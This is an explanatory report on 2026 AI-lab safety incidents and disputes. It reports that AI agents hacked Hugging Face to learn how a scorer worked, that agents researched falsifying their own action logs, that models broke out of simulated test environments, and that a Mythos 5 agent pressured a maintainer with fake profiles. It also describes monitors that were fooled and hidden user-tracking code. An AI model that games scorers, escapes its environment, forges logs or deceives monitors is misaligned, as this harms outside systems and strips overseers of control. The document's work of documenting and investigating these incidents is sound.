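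Anthropic then ran an experiment using the details OpenAI had published. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that it could pass by cheating, and placed it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face incident. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated outside systems. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. This suggests that flawed training tasks could produce similar behaviour at any lab, but Anthropic ran the experiment itself, and another AI model made up the results of every action.

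The same post also describes work that was not a reaction to OpenAI. Anthropic had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in April, and that spring it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

The effect of OpenAI's case on Google and Meta is less clear. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* says that by mid-August every major AI lab, which would include both companies, had reported cyber incidents. The timing is consistent with OpenAI's admission having prompted them to look for incidents, but doesn't establish it. They also had another reason to look, because METR had recently documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

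### The pauses of August

On 7 August, OpenAI said it would slow the development of Astra, its next major model, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber ability in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra played no part in the Hugging Face breach. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused some training for two weeks.

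*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) links the pause to the breach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the breach and the early evidence about Astra as separate reasons for tightening its safeguards, and says that rapid progress in its internal research made the work more urgent. It is therefore unclear how much of the pause the breach alone would have caused. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always promised to act if its models' abilities advanced faster than its safety work. He also told a newsletter writer that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they sometimes acted against the goals their developers intended.

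Four days earlier, Anthropic had taken a different position, saying that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had published. It said those safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Axios described the two companies as publicly diverging and said OpenAI was now the more cautious one.

Two weeks later the difference looked much smaller. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in a post that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which a model learns by trial and error, for "several weeks". It had also kept external cyber evaluations suspended for longer than internal ones. Anthropic gave no dates for the training pause but listed it among the changes of the past month, so the pause was probably under way when the company said that no pause was required. The statement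 and the pause are compatible, since a lab can stop its riskiest training tasks while it continues to develop the model. But anyone following the news in mid-August would have thought that only OpenAI had stopped any training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) corrected that impression on 1 September.

The prospect of stock market listings gave each company a reason to present its choice as the responsible one. OpenAI also had to think about its staff after several senior safety employees left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, considered OpenAI's effort legitimate and argued that more researchers would have left if it had not paused. Helen Toner called the pause a positive sign.

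Anthropic's later tests partly support its confidence in its safeguards. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents. A different kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Python malware, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the whole environment as simulated.

### What METR and Redwood could check

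Two METR researchers and one from Redwood agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and started work on site that evening. OpenAI revealed the agents' message board at a security conference on 5 August. The investigators published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

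OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores. The agents' motive matters to any lab running similar tests, because hiding the answers better would probably not have stopped them.

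The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, which affects how labs investigate incidents. They succeeded on a small scale in roughly 7% of the transcripts. The investigators saw only obvious trials of the technique but could not rule out subtler cases.

The investigators' independence also improved the evidence. On their first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. The investigators then traced 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that had written them. From this they estimated that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, which gave outsiders a kind of assurance that OpenAI's own report could not have given.

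OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 July as the start date. The period excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the days after 13 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned repairs were adequate, so rivals could not learn from the review whether OpenAI was now safe.

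The investigators could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, and it limited the public version to 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version. METR stated that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. It took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

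Three people could not read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so METR had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that these assistants made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing, and it could not rule out that they had lied. The number of messages is therefore more reliable than the conclusions about the goals of the agents under review, which depended more on the assistants' summaries. METR disclosed these weaknesses in detail, which is a good reason to trust the rest of its account.

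### Anthropic's changing explanation

In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", and listed this among the differences between its case and OpenAI's. A harness is the software that runs a model during a test, so Anthropic was mostly blaming the setup. Its main evidence was that Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

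On 10 August, Greg Casar (2026) and 21 other members of Congress questioned that evidence in a letter to Amodei. They pointed out that Anthropic's own research had found that a model's stated reasoning often omits what drives its behaviour, and they asked whether the company had tested Claude's stated belief in any other way. They also cited a test, reported by UK AISI on 4 August, in which an agent running on Mythos 5 reportedly tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person in charge. UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection could not explain what it did.

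Anthropic replied on 24 August. Casar called the reply insufficient because the company had not released its logs and had left most of the questions at least partly unanswered. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, later quoted Anthropic as telling Congress in a letter that the incidents came from the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and wrote that the company had since walked the letter back. His remarks appear in a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduced. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter better.

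Calvin does not date the letter in his list. If he meant the reply of 24 August, Anthropic published a less favourable reading on 31 August, in a post that named two alignment problems in the incidents. If he meant a later letter, Anthropic gave Congress a milder account than it had already given the public, which would be worse.

In a later and much fuller assessment, Anthropic withdrew the July explanation. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements, an objection the August letter from Congress had raised. Its researchers had edited the evidence shown to the models and rerun them from chosen points in the transcripts. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and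 recklessness as well as to the open connection.

The reruns also weakened one reassuring part of the July account. Anthropic had taken some comfort from its newest model stopping when it realised its target was real, but in most of the reruns the same model carried on attacking. A recreated version of the test still gives some support for the hope that newer models behave better. In that test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

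In Anthropic's defence, it published the July account a week after the search began because it wanted to disclose quickly. The account's basic facts have held up, and other labs could reasonably have acted on them at once. Its explanation was much less reliable, and was wrong in a way that favoured the company. According to the later assessment, Opus 4.7 also deleted records at the company it attacked, which Anthropic had not mentioned in July.

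Anthropic's July review missed an incident. In August, while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation that METR had not yet begun, staff found a set of tests with internet access that the review had overlooked. One of those tests contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6. It dated from January, three months before the earliest case Anthropic had disclosed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

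## Withdrawing model access from a competitor

Anthropic responded to OpenAI's breach mainly by changing its own tests, but a lab can also stop supplying its models to a rival that is a customer. Anthropic restricted access for the coding company Windsurf in June 2025, for OpenAI that August and for xAI in January 2026. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would cut off the coding tool Cursor. The suppliers acted because of their contract terms, who owned the customer, or how they predicted the customer would behave. None of them showed that the customer's own models or safeguards were unsafe. The cases are still relevant to safety disputes, because a lab that cut off a rival on safety grounds would use the same kinds of contract and affect the same kinds of user.

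### What stops working and what remains

Software companies use a lab's models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Cursor, an editor in which AI models help write code, buys this access in bulk, and its users choose a model from a menu. A user can also open an account with the lab and enter that account's API key, a kind of password, in Cursor. The lab then bills the user directly.

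Labs usually serve small customers on standard terms but negotiate with large ones. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the company typically uses custom contracts with large partners to ensure they follow its terms and to provide for safety at scale. Its contract with Cursor included a change-of-control clause, which lets one party cancel after another company buys the other. A supplier may want such a clause because it is willing to deal with an independent start-up but not with every company that might buy it. OpenAI could use the clause only for a limited time after the purchase, and the contract capped how much notice it could give.

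The planned cut-off would have removed OpenAI's models from Cursor's menu. It would also have removed some features, because several of the most convenient ones depend on model access that runs through Cursor itself, according to the newsletter Popular AI (2026) in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*. A personal key cannot replace those features. Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* reports that developers could still have used their own keys for ordinary requests at standard prices. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* says they could also have used Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, and that OpenAI would have kept supporting its own add-ons for the editor.

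The cut-off would have ended OpenAI's contract with a company it distrusted, but OpenAI's models would have kept producing code inside that company's software, Cursor. Each developer would have had a separate account, which OpenAI could have blocked if it saw misuse. That might have made large-scale copying harder.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026 and agreed in June to buy Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, for $60 billion in stock. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), SpaceX said its AI unit had by then been training a model jointly with Cursor for months. SpaceX and Cursor released Grok 4.5 together in July. When the purchase closed on 14 August, OpenAI was supplying a company owned by a rival lab.

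On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November. OpenAI said this 76-day notice was the longest the contract allowed. Cursor could choose an earlier date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. Cursor would keep its existing models until the shutoff but would get no new ones, including Astra, whose development OpenAI had slowed earlier that month.

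OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It said that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter. It also said that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI noted that xAI's own terms were similar.

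The xAI example is stronger because xAI's owner had conceded the breach, and access through Cursor might make that sort of misuse easier. The Twitter example is less informative about how SpaceX would treat a model. International Business Times Australia notes that Musk had once cut OpenAI off in a similar way. If that is the broken contract OpenAI meant, Twitter was the supplier and had not misused any OpenAI technology.

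OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of anything and praised its team. Techzine's *OpenAI withdraws models from Cursor following acquisition by SpaceX* describes the step as precautionary and aimed at the new owner. OpenAI raised safety twice, in the remark about custom contracts and in a sentence saying that more capable models gave the company "a new level of accountability" for how customers used Astra. Both concern the use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI did not argue in its post that a distilled copy might lack the original's safeguards, though it could have. Thibault Sottiaux, an OpenAI executive, summed up the decision as a matter of trust.

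SpaceX's side gave two very different answers, neither of which addressed the alleged breaches. Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder and by then a SpaceX executive, said that his company had relied on OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, and that the two teams were talking. Musk wrote that he couldn't care less and called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy, Shah and Kalia reported in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Truell's figure suggests that the cut-off would have done Cursor limited damage, though he had an obvious reason to play it down.

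OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. On 12 November it extended the access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build. The editor would keep OpenAI's models and gain the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* says that the agreement has stronger protections governing how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

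OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind and let SpaceX have the model it had most wanted to keep from the company. It credited technical progress by the two teams, and protections on outputs would address its complaint about distillation, so the agreement may have solved the problem it described in August. Clubic relays TechCrunch's guesses at commercial motives, that OpenAI wanted revenue before a stock market listing and that SpaceX hoped to rent it data centres, but nothing confirms either. Without the text of the protections, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI received good assurances or decided to go ahead without them.

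### Anthropic's three restrictions

In June 2025 Varun Mohan, chief executive of the coding-tool company Windsurf, wrote on X that Anthropic had cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. He objected to the decision and the short notice, and said Windsurf had offered to pay for the full capacity. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. Two days later Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at a TechCrunch conference that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting partners.

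Anthropic did not present the withdrawal as a safety measure. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf then fell through, another start-up, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July, and Windsurf's users got Claude back, which supports Kaplan's explanation. Anthropic had acted on the expected change of owner, as OpenAI later did with Cursor, but before any sale was complete.

In the dispute with OpenAI that August, Anthropic told Wired that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5, in breach of terms that forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. According to Wired's sources, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing it with its own models on coding, writing and the handling of dangerous subjects such as self-harm. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems was standard in the industry and helped to improve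 safety. It called the decision to withdraw its access disappointing, given that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. By making this exception, Anthropic accepted much of OpenAI's argument. The two companies still disagreed about whether OpenAI had used its access for more than testing, and no outside body appears to have examined the usage records that could show whether it had.

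In January 2026, staff at xAI found that Claude models had stopped responding in Cursor. In a leaked memo, xAI co-founder Tony Wu told them that Cursor had attributed this to a new policy Anthropic was enforcing against all its major competitors. He expected xAI's productivity to suffer but thought the loss would push the company to build its own coding tools. Because Wu was relaying Cursor's explanation, the memo is good evidence of xAI's reaction but weaker evidence of Anthropic's reasons. If the policy was as he described it, xAI lost access because it was a competitor, regardless of its safety record.

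Seven months later, within hours of OpenAI's notice, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said that Anthropic would keep increasing the computing power behind Claude in Cursor, and he welcomed the editor's future at SpaceX. By then Anthropic had a partnership with SpaceX and was reportedly paying it $1.25 billion a month for data centre capacity. Anthropic's two decisions can be reconciled, because selling to a tool with many outside users is different from equipping a rival's engineers. Still, it would be hard to explain both decisions by a judgement about whether Musk's AI companies were safe.

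### How fast a safety cut-off could work

A supplier can switch off an account in minutes, as happened to xAI's staff. OpenAI gave Cursor the longest notice available, which suggests that it saw no urgent danger in the models Cursor already had. A lab that believed a customer was using its model for cyberattacks could hardly justify 76 more days of access, so it would need a contract that allowed immediate suspension.

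OpenAI's refusal to supply new models is a better precedent for a safety measure. It could take effect immediately, and it withheld the most capable model while letting developers keep the tools they were already using. If the suspicion had proved groundless, OpenAI could have released Astra to Cursor later, though the delay would have lost it some business.

A supplier has to use a change-of-control clause soon after the purchase, often before the new owner has done anything with the supplier's technology. If OpenAI had waited for evidence of misuse, it would have lost this right to cancel. Giving notice on the basis of past conduct kept its options open, and the long notice period gave both companies time to negotiate. In practice the notice worked much like an interim measure, although OpenAI had announced a permanent end and named no condition that would make it reconsider.

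### Who pays for it

The developers who used OpenAI's models in Cursor had no part in the alleged breaches, but OpenAI acknowledged that its decision would mainly affect them. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) explains that European law probably gave them little help. Since September 2025, EU rules have let cloud customers change provider on two months' notice and move their data within 30 days, but nobody has ruled on whether access to a model through an API counts as a cloud service. Even if it does, the rules protect only customers who want to leave a provider, so they would not help developers whose provider had cut them off.

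SpaceX would have lost less from the cut-off. The Next Web judged OpenAI's leverage weak because SpaceX, Cursor's owner, now had its own frontier model, and Anthropic was already offering more access to another. If the suspected failure had been in SpaceX's own models, the cut-off might even have moved some users onto the models under suspicion.

### Whether labs can still test each other

A lab that cuts off a rival's access to its models stops the rival from examining them, but it can still test the rival's products if the rival keeps them open. A lab that withdrew service over a safety concern would therefore lose a skilled critic of its own systems, and the rival might retaliate by closing its own API. OpenAI pointed out in its 2025 reply to Anthropic that it had not closed its API.

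Anthropic's exception is meant to prevent this loss, but it is hard to police. A safety test and an attempt at distillation can look much the same to the supplier, since both involve a customer sending many prompts and storing the answers. They differ mostly in what the customer does with the answers afterwards. A supplier could ask for named testing accounts, a limit on the number of requests and a promise not to train on the results. If it also chose which tests to allow, it could block the most embarrassing ones.

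There is little public evidence of how well the carve-out worked. Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of their joint tests later in August 2025, but they had done the testing before the cut-off, so the results do not show that access continued. Wu mentioned no exception for xAI in the memo. OpenAI did not discuss safety testing in its notice to Cursor either, though that notice concerned the supply of models to a code editor, not a ban on xAI's researchers. A supplier's carve-out also cannot preserve access if the customer ends it, as Alibaba did when it banned Claude Code.

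### When the supplier also competes

OpenAI sells its own coding tool, Codex, which competes with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the withdrawal strengthened Codex and turned model access into "a competitive instrument". Anthropic has the same conflict of interest, because Claude Code competes with both Windsurf and Cursor.

OpenAI gave the maximum notice and left developers several ways to keep using its models in Cursor, which fits badly with a simple attempt to hurt a competitor. But those choices also retained paying customers and limited anger among developers whom OpenAI wanted to win for Codex, so they don't show what its motive was.

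A lab that withdraws a rival's access on safety grounds will be suspected of acting for competitive reasons, especially because labs have, since 2025, openly cut off rivals for being rivals. The lab would be easier to believe if it named the failure, gave its evidence to someone outside both companies, said what would restore access, and had treated a non-competing customer the same way. OpenAI's August notice listed past breaches and a date, but not what SpaceX could do to keep the service, and the agreement that restored it is confidential.

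## Anthropic's accusations against Alibaba and Alibaba's ban on Claude Code

Unlike American labs that cut one another off, Anthropic and the Chinese technology group Alibaba do not share a legal system. In June 2026, Anthropic told US senators that people linked to Alibaba had copied Claude's abilities on a huge scale. In July, Alibaba barred its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, because outside developers had found hidden code in it. Anthropic's complaint was largely commercial, with a safety argument attached, and Alibaba, whose Qwen lab trains AI models, had a competing product to promote.

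### The letter to the Senate Banking Committee

Anthropic addressed its letter of 10 June, the day before a hearing on AI, to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the committee's chair and senior Democrat. The accusation became public two weeks later. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Anthropic alleged in the letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba and Qwen had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic alleged that their purpose was distillation and called it the largest such attack it knew of on its models.

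In the letter, Anthropic asked Congress to make it easier for US labs to share information about these campaigns, penalise the labs responsible, and close loopholes that give Chinese labs access to advanced American chips. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* adds that the campaign allegedly targeted software engineering, long tasks and agentic reasoning, which a model needs to plan and carry out a series of steps. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, Alibaba had no comment and Anthropic's spokesperson declined to discuss specifics.

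The total averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily produce, so the volume doesn't establish distillation. Anthropic also has to show that the accounts were working together and that Alibaba was behind them, and press reports of the letter give almost no evidence on either point. Anthropic does not appear to have published the letter.

### The accusations of February

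Anthropic had given more detail four months earlier, when it accused three other Chinese developers. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes to them more than 16 million exchanges made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Alleged exchanges | Alleged targets | Anthropic's stated basis for naming the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive replies | Request data that led to specific researchers |
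| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, reasoning, long tasks | Not public |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly bought access from resellers who ran large networks of false accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. Anthropic said it recognised distillation when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at the same narrow skill. This pattern is better evidence than volume, because ordinary customers rarely behave that way. Anthropic also observed that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model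 within 24 hours of the release, but this is weaker evidence because ordinary developers also rush to try new models.

The resellers make the counts uncertain. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, so Anthropic had to decide which exchanges belonged to which lab. Alibaba's ban on Claude Code suggests that its staff were presumably using the tool, and their everyday programming would also have reached Anthropic as software engineering requests from disguised accounts. Anthropic may well have separated this work from distillation, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

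Anthropic said that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own systems. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that by April the three companies were sharing such information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. A second company's records are stronger evidence than Anthropic's word alone, but the partners also compete with the accused labs, so their agreement is not an independent review.

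### How a copy could lose its safeguards

Anthropic's safety argument depends on which answers the distilling lab collects. If the lab's prompts are about programming, the new model gets better at programming. It learns to refuse dangerous requests only if the training data includes refusals, and a lab that wants coding skill has little reason to collect them. Distillation can't copy some safeguards, such as Fable 5's classifiers, because they are separate from the model.

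The copy could therefore have much of the original's ability and few of its protections. If the lab then lets anyone download the model, no company can monitor the model's users or withdraw it. Anthropic also warned that foreign labs could pass such models to military, intelligence and surveillance agencies.

The weakest step in Anthropic's argument is the claim that a distilled copy of Claude will remain without safeguards. Anthropic wrote that distilled models are "unlikely to retain" them, but its February post gave no test results, and the lab that trains the copy can add its own. A distiller also can't train on answers that Claude refuses to give. The argument therefore seems stronger for hacking, which draws on general programming skill, than for biological weapons, where Claude should refuse the most useful questions.

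Outsiders could check part of this without Anthropic's records. Alibaba has released many Qwen models openly, so a testing body could measure how readily they help with dangerous requests. Poor results would support the worry about safeguards but would not show that the models' skills came from Claude.

### What outside researchers disputed

Most of the public criticism concerned how much distillation matters. Anthropic says the accused labs' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, accepted that data from leading models gives a new model a useful start in reasoning but denied that it is the main driver of Chinese progress. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, took a similar view in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. Anthropic had said that DeepSeek used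 Claude to grade answers during reinforcement learning, and Lambert replied that this did not mean the effect was substantial. If Lambert and Beren are right, the safety and commercial harms are both smaller than Anthropic suggests.

Lambert also objected to the term "distillation attacks", warning in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that it could make a normal research method look like a crime. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The objection is fair, but it doesn't address the alleged fake accounts. LawAI, a legal research institute, accepted that distillation has legitimate uses but concluded that some Chinese developers appeared to go well beyond ordinary practice. It relied on Anthropic's February figures, so its conclusion is not separate evidence that those figures are right.

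Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argued that labs inside large technology companies need distillation less because they can use data from the rest of the business. This gives some reason to doubt that Alibaba had a strong motive to distil. The article did not rule out that such labs distil anyway, and said that Anthropic would have named them by then if it had caught them. It appeared after Anthropic sent the letter but before the press reported it.

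The fullest Chinese reply, Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), appeared in May, before the accusation against Alibaba. It accused American labs of a double standard and of using security to shut out competitors. It noted that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley had built well-known models from the outputs of OpenAI's systems. Its other example, a Cursor model built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, is less apt, because Moonshot had released Kimi openly and Cursor needed no false accounts to use it. The article also noted that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The settlement makes it awkward for Anthropic to defend intellectual property, but it does not show whether Alibaba did what the letter alleged.

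### Anthropic's commercial interest

If Alibaba had copied Claude and given the copy excellent safeguards, most of the safety objection would disappear, but Anthropic would still face a cheaper competitor trained partly on its own work. Much of Anthropic's letter was about this competition. Anthropic complained that Chinese labs avoided the cost of research and training, and called the result a "massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors". None of the letter's three reported requests involved testing a copied model or repairing its safeguards.

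Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors valued it at $965 billion. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, who said the accusation might make the company look strategically important, but investors would probably worry more about its future profits. Publicity about copying could therefore both help and hurt Anthropic, while government action against the copiers would have helped it more clearly.

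The accusation had effects before anyone outside Anthropic had checked it. Alibaba's US-traded shares fell more than 3% on the day the letter became public. Two senators planned an amendment that would blacklist or sanction Chinese firms found to have improperly used the outputs of American models. Existing export controls offered little recourse because, as former Commerce Department official Kevin Wolf told Osmonbekov, querying a model through an API is not exporting it.

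Anthropic's request to penalise Chinese labs should have met the same standard of technical proof that the company demanded when the government restricted Fable 5 two days after the letter. The public evidence against Alibaba fell well short of that standard.

### The hidden marker in Claude Code

At the end of June, the Reddit user LegitMichel777 reported that Claude Code was secretly checking whether some users had links to China. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* says that the check had been there since version 2.1.91, released on 2 April, and that Anthropic's release notes did not mention it.

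A developer known as Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, took apart a later version and published the relevant code. It contained a check that did nothing when requests went straight to Anthropic, as they normally do. When a user routed requests through another address, such as a company gateway or a reseller, the program compared that address with a concealed list of Chinese companies, AI labs and resellers, which included Alibaba's corporate domain. It also checked whether the computer was set to a Chinese time zone. The program hid the results in the line that gives the model today's date, by swapping the apostrophe for a near-identical character and changing hyphens to slashes.

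The marker could record only three yes-or-no answers: whether the address was on the list, whether it contained the name of a Chinese lab, and whether the time zone was Chinese. Nothing in the published code let Anthropic take control of a computer or copy its files. Thereallo called the check "not a malicious feature" but criticised Anthropic for hiding it in a tool that can read files and run commands. Thereallo also pointed out that someone determined to copy Claude could defeat the check by changing the address or the time zone, so it would mostly catch ordinary developers with unusual setups.

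Other developers also examined the program. ChinaTechNews.com's *Did Anthropic secretly monitor Chinese Claude Code users?* (2026) mentions a verification report on GitHub that covered three versions. Schmalbach's *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* describes the same mechanism.

Anthropic did not deny it. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, wrote that the check was an experiment begun in March to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He said that the team had since built stronger protections, had meant to remove the check for some time, and would remove it in the next day's release. Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* notes that Anthropic has published no dedicated technical account of the episode. It is therefore unclear what Anthropic did with the signals, or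 whether they helped it trace the traffic it blamed on Alibaba. They could have, since the check was running throughout the alleged campaign.

### Alibaba's ban

On 2 July, Alibaba told staff that it had put Claude Code on a list of high-risk software and that they could not use it in the office from 10 July. The internal notice cited "back-door risks" and a "comprehensive evaluation", according to *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026) in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Alibaba does not seem to have published the evaluation.

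A "backdoor" usually means a hidden way into a system, which does not describe the published code well. But the code did show that Anthropic had covertly sorted users by their apparent links to China. Alibaba's own domain was on the hidden list, so the company had good reason to distrust Claude Code.

Six days after Alibaba's notice, a vulnerability database run by China's industry ministry issued a warning about Claude Code. China Economic Review's *China issues security alert over Claude Code* (2026) relays the claim that the tool could send users' location and identity-related identifiers to remote servers without consent. The time-zone check partly supports the claim about location, but it revealed only a Chinese time zone, not the user's location. The database advised users to uninstall affected versions or upgrade to one without the alleged backdoor. Alibaba's ban also covered the repaired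 versions.

Alibaba may have doubted that the repair was complete, or decided that a supplier that had hidden one check might hide another. It also had its own coding tool, Qoder, to offer instead. Business Today's *Alibaba tells employees to stop using Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that the company recommended Qoder, and describes the ban as part of a wider effort by Chinese technology companies to rely less on American software. Stan (2026), in *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged*, lists Qoder among the products likely to benefit from the government's warning. The ban came eight days after the distillation accusation became public, but no published evidence shows that it was retaliation.

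### Two claims and no shared reviewer

Claude Code runs on users' own computers, so outsiders could check whether the marker existed. Developers with no evident tie to either company confirmed within days that it did, but they could not see what happened to the signals on Anthropic's servers. Alibaba said it had based the ban on an evaluation, which Anthropic could not examine.

The distillation claim is much harder to test because a reviewer would need both Anthropic's records and the data Alibaba used to train its models. Anthropic has a legitimate reason not to give Alibaba its records, since they would show how it detects copying. Alibaba is just as unlikely to open its training data to an American rival. There appears to be no reviewer that both companies and their governments trust. Neither government could easily act as a neutral judge, since the White House had already accused China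 of copying American models in April and the Chinese ministry had sided against Claude Code in its database.

Even without an independent reviewer, Anthropic's action needed more proof than Alibaba's. Alibaba changed its own staff's tools, which it could reverse in a day, and the confirmed facts about the marker gave it a reasonable basis for caution. Anthropic asked a government to punish a rival, which would be far harder to undo. It could have strengthened its case by letting an outside evaluator examine a sample of the prompts and the data linking the accounts to Alibaba. The evaluator could have judged whether the traffic looked like distillation, but would have needed Alibaba's cooperation to determine whether the answers were used to train Qwen.

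## Public accusations against Grok and Claude

In July 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. In November 2026, customers and small AI developers accused Anthropic's Claude models of sabotaging their work. Anyone could check whether xAI had published a report, but the claims about Claude mostly concerned intent, which is much harder to establish. Even so, Anthropic had given people some reason to believe those claims.

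### Grok 4's missing safety report

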